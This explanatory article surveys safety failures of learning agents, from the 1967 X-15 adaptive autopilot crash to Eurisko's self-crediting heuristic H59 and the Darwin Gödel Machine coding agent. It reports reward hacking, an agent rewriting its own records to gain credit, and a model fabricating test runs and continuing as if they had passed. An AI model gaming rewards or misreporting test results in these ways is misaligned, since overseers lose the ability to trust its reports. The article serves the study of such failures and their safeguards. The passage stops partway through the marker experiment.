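# Documented safety failures of learning agents and how they were prevented

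## What a learning agent is and where its failures are recorded

A learning agent is a system that acts and then changes how it acts in response to feedback. Some autopilots, spam filters and game-playing programs are learning agents, and so are many of the AI assistants that write software. The feedback may come during training, or later from the people and surroundings the system encounters in use. Either way, the agent can pick up habits that no designer wrote into it, and some of these habits have done damage. The known cases range from the crash of a research aircraft with an adaptive autopilot in 1967 to coding agents that, in 2026, passed their tests without doing the task.

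### The learning loop

The Nest household thermostat is a simple example of a learning agent. Its owner turns a dial to adjust the temperature, and the device records every adjustment and slowly learns the household's habits, as Scientific American's *Living with the Nest thermostat #1* explains. If it heats the house to 21 degrees at six in the evening, that is its action. If somebody finds the room stuffy and turns the dial down to 19, that is the feedback. The thermostat then updates its policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action, and heats the house a little less on later evenings. A thermostat's policy is not much more than a timetable, but in most recent agents the policy is a large trained neural network, which nobody can read as easily.

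The Nest cannot measure its owner's comfort, so it uses turns of the dial as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. This proxy can easily mislead it, because someone who turns up the heat for one evening when a guest is cold sends the same signal as someone who always finds the house chilly. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also took part in a three-week diary study. They liked the device on the whole, but its learning features disappointed them, in part because, according to Yang and Newman, the system could not understand the intent behind the behaviour it sensed. Some of them found ways to work around this. These problems were annoyances, but the same gap between signal and intent has had worse results in more powerful systems.

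The Nest is an example of online learning because it keeps learning in its owner's home. Many agents in the recent cases learned mainly before release, through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the agent tries an action, a program scores it with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the risks with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Suppose the robot's reward is higher when its camera sees fewer messes. After enough attempts, the robot becomes very good at earning a high reward. It will usually do this by cleaning, but it could also block its camera, because the reward is the same whether the messes are gone or the camera can't see them.

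This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Choosing a better number to reward does not obviously fix it. If the designers reward the robot for each mess it clears up, it may make messes in order to clear them. If they notice that cleaning an office normally uses a lot of bleach, and reward the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connected the bleach example with Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use a wider term, specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying another's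 homework to get the reward for doing well. The comparison is only partly apt, because the student knows what the teacher wanted, while an agent can find the shortcut without any representation of what its designers wanted.

An agent with a good reward can still go wrong. It has to try actions to find out what reward they earn, and a cleaning robot might try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. It may also learn strategies that are harmless in an office but dangerous on a factory floor. The consequences depend on where the learning happens. A failure in simulation usually wastes only some computing and research time. A failure during training on real infrastructure can do real damage, even before the product is released. When the agent fails in use, the harm falls on customers or bystanders, who may not know that the system is learning.

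The setting can also determine which failures are possible. Amodei and colleagues mention an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly varies and selects designs, was meant to produce a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The radio would have had no signal to pick up in a simulation that didn't include the computer.

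An episode counts as a documented safety failure of a learning agent only if the agent learned the harmful behaviour and someone responsible for the system, or a careful investigator, recorded what happened. The first condition excludes ordinary software bugs, as well as a chatbot that turns abusive because an employee edited its standing instructions badly. The second excludes many compelling stories that have no such record.

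### From proposals to post-mortems

Researchers were worrying about the safety of learning agents well before they had many failures to study. In March 2002 AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium called "Safe Learning Agents" in Palo Alto, California. The table of contents lists ten papers, most of them proposals, on subjects from the control of RL systems to "user-agent value alignment". Bryson and Hauser's *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, a summary of a grant application, suggested that primates might have evolved solutions to the problem of safe learning that engineers could copy. Another paper argued that RL was a poor basis for safe systems because its results emerge from training and are hard to predict. It recommended logic-based learning instead, but the field went on to favour RL.

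One contribution did report a failure. It concerned Blackbox, a program that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal and that had done well in recent planning competitions. An added component learned rules for guiding its search. The experimenters wanted to know what happens when such a program has to apply its rules almost as soon as it has learned them, with no time to test them in isolation. Blackbox then solved far fewer problems than before. This was a safety failure in the experimenters' sense, because they called an agent safe if people could predict its future behaviour, and people generally expect a program that learns to go on solving whatever it could already solve. Nobody was in danger, and the experiment covered only one planner with one learning algorithm.

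*Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, by Miller, Massey and Gardner, describes Motorola's Driver Advocate, a planned assistant that would watch a driver's attention and decide how and when to present warnings, adapting to the driver and car. The assistant counted as safe if its recommendations made the driver no more likely to choose wrongly than they would be without it. Motorola's engineers proposed to write each agent as a formal specification, in which some rules are constraints on behaviour. A learning component could add or change rules, producing a new specification. The engineers would prove whichever constraints they could and have the system monitor the rest while it ran. Until they had enough experience with the adapted agent to trust it, the car would also run the old agent on the same job, in case the new one answered too late or broke a constraint.

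It is a sensible design, and engineers still use versions of it. But in 2002 the project was only beginning, and Miller and colleagues had no results from the road. They also identified the design's weak point, which is that a monitor can detect a late answer immediately, but the quality of the advice becomes clear only afterwards, from what the driver and the car did next. They listed how much experience would justify trusting the new agent as an open question.

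*Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002), another paper from the symposium, describes how agents that learn successfully can do damage together. Jensen and Lesser gave an example, which they said was hypothetical, where one agent improves its own performance, the others stay as they were, and the whole system gets worse. Designers of multi-agent systems commonly assume that the system would improve. In the example, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units for each of them, which leaves 80 units of useful work, exactly the 8 that each agent needs. An eleventh agent then starts using the processor because it does better that way. Switching now uses 22 units, useful work drops to 78, and each agent's equal share falls to about 7.1. One common remedy is to charge agents a price that reflects the true cost of what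 they use. Jensen and Lesser closed by asking researchers to identify, investigate and catalogue such cases.

A catalogue of failures depends on people who are willing to report them. In August 2002, a European machine-learning conference in Helsinki included a workshop for research that had not worked, named after the Salon des Refusés, the Paris exhibition of paintings rejected by the official jury. The call for papers, *Le Salon des Refusés* (Fuernkranz, 2002), criticised journals and conferences for favouring successes in a field where failures happen regularly. It described failures as the field's own "negative examples", the kind of data from which a learning program learns what to avoid. Submissions had to describe a significant and unexpected failure and discuss its causes. In the summer of 2008, much of an issue of AI Magazine (2008) covered what went wrong in AI projects and why.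 Michael Wooldridge wrote about heavyweight AI solutions that hurt a startup, and Neil Jacobstein contributed an article titled "Often, It's Not About the AI". Accounts like these are candid about failed projects, but a failed project is different from harmful behaviour that a system has learned.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which designers had a task in mind and the system they built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. The objective may be mistaken, as in reward hacking. It may be right but impractical to check often, so that the agent learns from an easier approximation. Or the objective may be fine but the learning process may cause harm, as when a cleaning robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.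 The paper describes few real accidents. The robot is hypothetical, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that work on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical. They wrote that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, such problems might not occur, or developers could correct them without too much harm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the original paper's categories with real events. It lists two fatal crashes under safe exploration: one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016, and one in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. As a safeguard, Uber's managers could review how the drivers behind the wheel behaved, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that they rarely did so and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The paper's example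 of expensive oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. A new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer on the basis of results that included only four lung-cancer patients, but Watson did not change its recommendations.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that the reported cause of such failures is hardly ever a technical malfunction, and usually a set of poor interactions between systems, users and organisations. This describes their cases convincingly, but the cases fit the categories awkwardly because none involved harmful behaviour acquired through learning. Neither car had found its fatal behaviour by trial and error, and Watson's trouble was that it failed to adapt. It is still useful to ask who was supposed to be watching a learning agent, and whether they were.

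By then, cases of learned misbehaviour were already scattered across blogs and conference papers. The post *Specification gaming examples in AI* merged several earlier collections into one master list, restricted to behaviours that are clearly hacks and not merely poor solutions. Readers can add to it through a form. Incident databases came later, and the best known, the AI Incident Database, opened to the public in 2020. These databases include incidents based on harm, whatever the mechanism, and rely heavily on press reports, which seldom establish whether a system learned the behaviour. The newest and most detailed sources are post-mortems, published accounts in which the organisation responsible explains what failed, why, and what it changed. AI companies began to issue them for learned behaviour in 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI explained first ChatGPT's flattery and then its references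 to goblins.

### What the record leaves out

Researchers still have little to gain from publishing a failure. Ten years after the Helsinki workshop, *The Silver Lining* (Vanschoren and Duivesteijn, 2012) introduced another workshop on unexpected results and repeated the complaint about publication bias. One of the workshop's four papers shows how the bias operates. George Forman of HP Labs had built a program to sort Hewlett-Packard's technical support documents into more than 230 topics, but it persistently performed badly. The cause was a single topic, lists of software patches, whose distinctive vocabulary crowded out the words the program needed to recognise the others. Forman fixed this by having the program select useful words from each topic in turn. Reviewers considered the problem atypical and the remedy ad hoc. They changed their minds after he showed gains on an artificially balanced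 collection of computer-science papers, where the average score rose from 50% to 61.2%, and on 18 more ordinary datasets. Forman's program was a classifier and not an agent, but anyone reporting a strange failure on private data faces the same objections from reviewers.

Companies report on their own failures. They hold the logs, the training data and the definition of the reward, so no outsider could write an equally detailed account. They also decide which failures to describe and how far back to trace the causes. The NTSB could tell Uber that its managers had neglected their own safeguards, but a company that writes its own post-mortem has less reason to reach such a finding, and few failures of learning agents have had an outside investigator of that kind. A company's admission that its own reward signal caused the trouble deserves more trust than its claim that the problem is now solved,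 because the admission goes against its interest.

The master list of specification gaming includes a story about someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. The story is short and funny, but it rests on one person's word. The list's compiler later said that the list had been surprisingly influential for the little work it took, and concluded that safety outreach does better when it is fun. That is probably true, and it means that less amusing failures, such as Blackbox solving fewer problems when it learned continuously, are repeated less. The best-known failures are therefore a poor guide to the most common or the most serious ones.

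Prevented failures are the hardest to find. Amodei and colleagues note that developers can catch an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop in testing, or replace it when its results are bad, temporarily losing some revenue. Few people write papers about such cases. If Motorola's scheme had gone into cars and worked as intended, the old agent would have stepped in whenever the new one faltered, and the driver would have noticed nothing. A lack of further incidents is therefore weak evidence that a countermeasure works, since the incidents might have stopped for some other reason or gone unreported. Better evidence comes from running the same agent with and without the safeguard, or at least from counting the bad behaviour before and after the change.

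## The adaptive autopilot in the X-15 crash of 1967 and the protection of later aircraft

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a rocket-powered American research aircraft, broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft had an adaptive controller, an autopilot that adjusts its own gains in flight. A gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. If an aircraft is rolling at one degree per second when it should be steady, a controller with a gain of 0.5 moves the control surfaces by half a degree to stop the roll, and one with a gain of 2 moves them by two degrees. The aircraft wallows if the gain is too low, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and the controls start to oscillate. The crash was the first fatal aerospace accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, and it was still the only one when Dennehy, Orr and colleagues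 reviewed it for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014).

### How the MH-96 set its gains

An X-15 needed very different gains within a single flight. In about 12 minutes, it dropped from a B-52 bomber at about 14 kilometres, climbed to the edge of space under rocket power, and glided back to land. Near the top there was almost no air for the tail to push against, so small rocket thrusters turned the aircraft. Lower down, a slight movement of the tail turned it sharply. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had Honeywell's MH-96, which set them automatically without measuring the air.

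NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a circuit computed how an ideal X-15 would respond, with the rotation building up over roughly half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 compared this with the aircraft's actual rotation, multiplied the difference by its gain, and moved the tail accordingly. A gain changer kept raising the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, which meant it was close to instability. If the oscillation grew beyond a preset size, the gain changer lowered the gain. The oscillation appeared at a higher gain in thin air than in thick air.

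The MH-96 was a learning agent, although it learned only one number, the gain, for each axis of rotation. It used the slight oscillation as a proxy for the right gain, but turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could look like that oscillation and make the gain drop when it should have stayed high. Slack in the linkage between the stick and the tail could also hide the oscillation and keep the gain too high. During re-entry, the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum even after the air had made the tail effective again, and the controls shook when a disturbance took up the slack.

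Engineers found much of this on a ground simulator that used the real hardware and made repairs before the first flight. They filtered the pilot's large, slow movements out of the signal to the gain changer, made the gain drop faster once shaking began, and slowed the electrically driven servos to about the speed of the actuators that moved the tail, 26 degrees per second. The system then flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed gains in most phases of flight and preferred it where the air was thin, and NASA judged it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. Thompson and Welsh note in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that all the adaptive systems NASA had flown, including this one, were experimental or prototypes.

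There had also been a warning on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch demand could leave no movement for roll control. In one incident, the pilot commanded modest pitch and some roll, and the servo reached its maximum speed and fell behind. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the fast oscillation that the gain changer relied on, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The oscillation then grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself.

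### The flight of 15 November 1967

This was the third X-15's 65th flight, and it carried a full schedule of experiments. One was a probe in a wing-tip pod that had not previously operated on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the sequence from the recordings. One minute after release, at an altitude of about 27 kilometres, the probe's motor began to arc. This disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes and put noise into all the data sent to the ground. Adams soon reported that warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments had come on.

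The pilot continued the programme. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Half a minute later he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation. The thrusters were working only intermittently. NASA's 1971 account suggests why electrical noise could have this effect. Noise lowered the gain, which the MH-96 used to decide when to engage the thrusters automatically. On another occasion, a pilot had switched from the automatic thrusters to the manual ones for this reason.

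Adams also switched to manual thrusters, which he controlled with a stick on his left. By then the aircraft had passed its highest point, which NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* gives as 266,000 feet, or 81 kilometres. He did not correct the heading error. About half a minute after changing sticks, he said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said that he was in a spin.

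After three turns the X-15 came out of the spin, through some combination of Adams's flying and its own aerodynamic stability, and entered an upside-down dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. Seven seconds later the MH-96 started to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second. The gain needed to come down as the air got thicker, but according to NASA's 1971 account, the system had saturated as it had on the two earlier flights, and the gain changer could no longer pick out the signal that would have lowered the gain. The oscillation left Adams without the control he needed to steady the aircraft. After 17 seconds of oscillation, the aircraft began to break up.

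### How much of the blame belongs to the adaptive system

Barshi and colleagues trace the accident first to managers rather than to the adaptive system. The managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues then blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. The controllers had seen the telemetry turn erratic and had acknowledged the warning lights, but after the drift had begun, one of them still told Adams, "You are looking real good, right on the heading, Mike." Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the signs of malfunction were clear.

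The cockpit display made matters worse. Adams had switched its main attitude instrument from normal mode to a rarely used precision mode for an experiment. When he took the left-hand stick, he seems to have responded to the instrument as though it were still in normal mode. He was also under an extremely heavy workload and had no backup source of reliable flight data. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that spatial disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments, although some earlier accounts had speculated that he was prone to it. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise attribute the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions.

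Still, the adaptive system was a large part of the cause. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that the final oscillation, which they say destroyed the aircraft, would probably not have happened if he had remembered. The aircraft had therefore survived the spin only to be broken up by the MH-96, although nobody can say whether Adams would otherwise have got home from the dive. The caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation is too simple, because much else went wrong in the three minutes before the dive.

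The pilot also had to remember a step to protect against a bad gain. The MH-96 had duplicate channels and monitors for failed parts, and these worked so well that pilots generally did not notice when a component failed in flight. But in the final dive, nothing disconnected the controller when it was still adapting and its gain was wrong.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the accident in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96 autopilot. They designed a replacement using methods that allow a proof of stability, which theorists took another two decades after the crash to develop. They argue that this controller would have kept the aircraft safe. A simulation is weaker evidence than a flight, but it let them test both controllers in the same emergency.

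### Why a gain can drift

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, date the basic idea to the 1950s. A group at MIT proposed changing a controller's parameter in whichever direction reduces the error most quickly, which is also how most neural networks learn today. Engineers soon found that such a controller could become unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the error. Over the following two decades theorists worked out versions that they could prove stable. A basic adaptation law looks like this:

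rate of change of θ = −γ × φ × e

Here θ is the parameter, such as a gain, e is the difference between the actual and the desired response, φ is the signal that the parameter multiplies, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The usual proof adds the squared error to the squared distance of the parameter from its ideal value and shows that this total never increases. But the proof assumes that the engineers' equations for the aircraft have the right form and lack only some of the numbers, and that no outside disturbance acts on the aircraft.

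Real systems break both assumptions because actuators take time to move, structures bend, and sensors pick up vibration. With an outside disturbance v, the total in the proof changes at a rate of the form −qe² + 2pev, where e is the error and p and q are positive constants. If the error is large, the first term dominates and the total falls. If the error is small compared with the disturbance, the second term can outweigh the first, so the total can rise and the parameter can move away from its ideal value even though the aircraft appears to be flying well.

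Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analyzed how adaptive control can fail. The adaptation law sets the gain by multiplying the error by a signal and adding up the products over time. If a vibration appears in both, the products usually don't average to zero, so the sum grows for as long as the vibration lasts. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this growth has no limit, even when the error stays small. They then argued that a large enough gain will excite whatever fast dynamics the engineers left out of their model, and checked the argument in simulations.

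Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple system with a pair of fast responses that the controller's design ignored. A standard stability calculation shows that the system is stable at any fixed feedback gain up to about 17, and the simulation started at 0.65. The controller received a constant command of 2, and the measured output included a vibration with an amplitude of 0.5. The output seemed to settle into a steady wobble, but the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant measurement error eventually caused the same instability, even with no vibration and no command. A smaller disturbance only delayed it. They found no existing algorithm that could stop this drift, and concluded that engineers could not use any of the existing algorithms with confidence.

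They also found a faster way to make the simulated system unstable. At one particular frequency, its response lagged by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose an error reinforced it. A command at that frequency caused violent instability while the gain was still in a range that should have been safe, but a command at about half the frequency caused none. This result is easier to discount, since Rohrs and colleagues chose the frequency deliberately and made the command large so that the failure would appear quickly. A designer can also restrict the commands, as they acknowledged, but cannot restrict disturbances. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the journal version under the same title, an editor's note said that the paper had caused years of discussion among specialists, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

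Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related failure called bursting, which can follow a long quiet period. A controller needs varied movements to learn how the aircraft responds, and steady flight provides few of them. Suppose each error in a simple system equals the previous error multiplied by 1 − θ. At θ = 1, the controller removes an error in one step. If disturbances push θ to 2 during a quiet period, the multiplier becomes −1, and any error changes sign at each step without shrinking. The resulting oscillation provides the varied movements the controller needs, so θ moves back to a safe value and the aircraft settles down. The drift can then begin again, and an operator who saw only the quiet periods would have no reason to suspect the controller.

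The MH-96 used a different rule, and its gain was too high on the last flight because saturation hid the oscillation. But in both cases, the controller raised its gain beyond what the physical system could follow, and the signal driving the adaptation did not bring the gain back down.

### Keeping the gain in check

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) describes the main fixes to the basic adaptive law. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be due to disturbance alone. Projection keeps the parameter within a fixed range. A leakage term constantly pulls the parameter back towards zero.

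An invented example shows the difference. A controller tries to hold an aircraft's rotation at zero, and its gain k starts at 1. Here the basic law raises the gain by γe² per second, where e is the error. Because a square is never negative, the gain cannot fall. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a sensor always shows an error of 0.2 degrees per second, whatever the controller does. The gain then rises by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 every second. Suppose also that the actuators cannot keep up with a gain above 3.

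| Version of the law | Change in gain per second | Gain after 100 seconds | Gain after 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic law | 0.02 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Dead zone for errors up to 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Upper bound of 2 | 0.02 until the gain reaches 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Leakage of 1% per second | 0.02 − 0.01k | 1.6 | 1.9 |

With the basic law, the aircraft reaches the edge of instability after 100 seconds, even though its error has not changed. All three repairs prevent this, but each has a drawback. The dead zone also ignores real errors below 0.3, and its designer must know how large the disturbances can get. The bound works only if the designer knows which gains are safe. Leakage does not need a hard limit, but it erases what the controller has learned. If the sensor error disappeared and the aircraft flew smoothly, a gain of 1 would fall to about 0.37 in 100 seconds, leaving the aircraft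 poorly damped when the next gust came. One variant scales the leakage with the size of the error, so the gain falls little in smooth flight.

Machine learning has close equivalents. Gaudio and colleagues point out that the simple leakage term is mathematically the same as a common penalty on large weights in neural networks, and they compare the dead zone with stopping training early. In machine learning, these techniques mainly stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, whereas an aircraft can become unstable without them.

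Limiting the range of the adaptive parameter is the most direct answer to Rohrs's example. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this keeps every signal in a simple adaptive system finite, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes those in the example. The range must include the gain that the aircraft needs, and the system must remain stable if the gain stays at its limit. The designer therefore has to know something about the dynamics that the model omits. The proof also shows only that the errors stay finite, so they could still be large enough to break an airframe.

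Later theory also accounts for actuator limits like those on the X-15. If the controller commands more movement than the actuator can deliver, it can calculate the shortfall and subtract its effect from the error before adapting. The controller then does not change its gain in response to error that no gain could have fixed. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that this method keeps the whole system bounded from any starting point if the aircraft is stable without its controller. If the aircraft is naturally unstable, the guarantee holds only for a limited range of starting conditions.

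### Learning controllers in later aircraft

These repairs restrict what a controller can learn, but engineers can instead limit how that learning affects the aircraft. A monitor tracks quantities such as speed, bank angle and structural load, and if one of them crosses a limit, it switches control to a simpler controller that the engineers have already tested. Motorola's planned Driver Advocate would have kept its old agent running for much the same reason. The monitor must act while the simpler controller can still recover the aircraft. During flight tests, a human pilot often provides further protection.

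Learn-to-Fly, a NASA project, tested whether a controller could learn an aircraft's behaviour during flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a test on a small remotely controlled aircraft. The engineers added a feedback loop to the flaps that was meant to make any roll double in half a second. The loop was too weak and left the aircraft neutrally stable, meaning it neither corrected a roll nor made it worse. The pilot took off in the normal configuration, climbed to the test altitude, and only then switched on the destabilising loop and the learning autopilot. Small programmed control movements gave the autopilot the varied data it needed.

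The aircraft rolled back and forth a few times and then followed its course, and a second trial went much the same way. The early errors were large because the controller had to fly the aircraft before it had a good model of it. When the pilot tried to fly the destabilised aircraft by hand, the first attempt produced some large roll oscillations. The second went better, but the pilot still found it difficult. The pilot then restored the stable configuration and landed. This comparison supports the learning controller, but it involved only a couple of trials of each kind and an aircraft that was less unstable than planned. Nobody was on board, and the engineers could remove the danger by switching off the loop that destabilised the aircraft.

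The US Air Force Test Pilot School has since validated another adaptive controller. A team at the University of Illinois built it to adapt to any aircraft with electronic flight controls. Edwards Air Force Base calls it much more robust than the X-15's in a photograph caption, which gives no test results.

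## Programs that changed their own rules or code, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The X-15's autopilot could change its gains but not the rule for changing them, whereas Eurisko could rewrite its own rules, including the rules for making new rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. Its predecessor, AM, had combined simple ideas about sets into more complex ones and got as far as prime numbers before its results deteriorated. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on conversations with Lenat, reports that the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, because he had written them for sets and they did not suit numbers. He let Eurisko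 experiment on its heuristics too.

### How Eurisko scored its heuristics

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored every concept as a record with named slots. Heuristics were records too, so one heuristic could copy another, change a condition and save the result as a new heuristic. A slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the concept had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko applied heuristics with a higher Worth first. Another slot, MyCreator, named the person or heuristic that had made the record.

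Worth changed with experience. In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. The Worth of energy guns dropped from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. After each battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets and wrote candidate design rules that would favour the winner. Its fleet won the national tournament that year, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat helped by going through the night's output every morning, deleting heuristics that looked wrong to him and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%.

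### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see what made it so valuable, so he monitored it. He found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had done nothing useful. In Johnson's account, the heuristic looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their MyCreator slots.

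This was an early case of reward hacking, and it required no intention to deceive. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules and gave more influence to those that earned credit, but it judged credit from records that any rule could edit. A rule could therefore gain more influence by editing the records than by making discoveries.

Lenat found this kind of behaviour particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. The fix was sensible, but Lenat gave it only one sentence. He did not explain exactly what the protected code covered or report whether similar heuristics appeared afterwards, so the evidence for the fix is much weaker than for the failure.

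Eurisko's ability to edit itself caused other accidents. During an experiment that Lenat later called ill-advised, Eurisko created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was also machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat had also written the program's main control loop as editable records, hoping that Eurisko would improve it, but the edits always introduced bugs.

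Lenat then gave Eurisko records about Lisp, its own programming language. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, which checks whether two things are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, which checks whether they have the same contents. Eurisko began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. The replacements occasionally helped, but most were bugs. Eurisko also found an operation that damaged the Lisp system it was running on, and Lenat had trouble stopping it from using this operation.

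Eurisko did correct some errors without help. One heuristic had several conditions joined by "and", and Eurisko made a variant that joined them with "or". The variant's conditions were met much more often, but the variant was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko found this in its usage records, deleted the variant, and wrote a rule against making such a change again. It could not catch H59 this way, because H59 was nearly the best rule in the system by Eurisko's own measure.

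### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Eurisko seldom improved its own code because almost any blind change to a large program breaks it. Language models can write changes that work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead.

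The agent is a body of Python code around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The model itself stays fixed. The code determines which tools the model can use, what it sees and how many attempts it makes, and this is the part that the agent can rewrite. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
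2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes that stage, and up to 200 in all if it is among the best. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak versions as well as strong ones. This proved useful because two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

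After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned, among other things, to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so the gains did not come only from exploiting quirks in one benchmark.

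The agent ran in a sandbox with strict time limits, and it could not edit the archive or the procedure that chose parents. These uneditable parts resemble Lenat's meta-level, but Zhang and colleagues fixed them to save computation and suggested letting the agent edit them in future. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can already edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

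### Invented test runs and missing markers

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude's input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its results without running it. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had verified, although it had run none of them. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent then continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

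Sakana AI presents this as reward hacking, but the label fits only loosely. The fabrication came from the underlying model, which the self-modification never changed. The agent therefore did not learn to fabricate by rewriting its code, though it did learn the next failure that way.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system again for 150 rounds, this time rewarding it for getting rid of fabricated tool use. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, a version could earn one point for avoiding fabrication and a second for using tools in every call to the model. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

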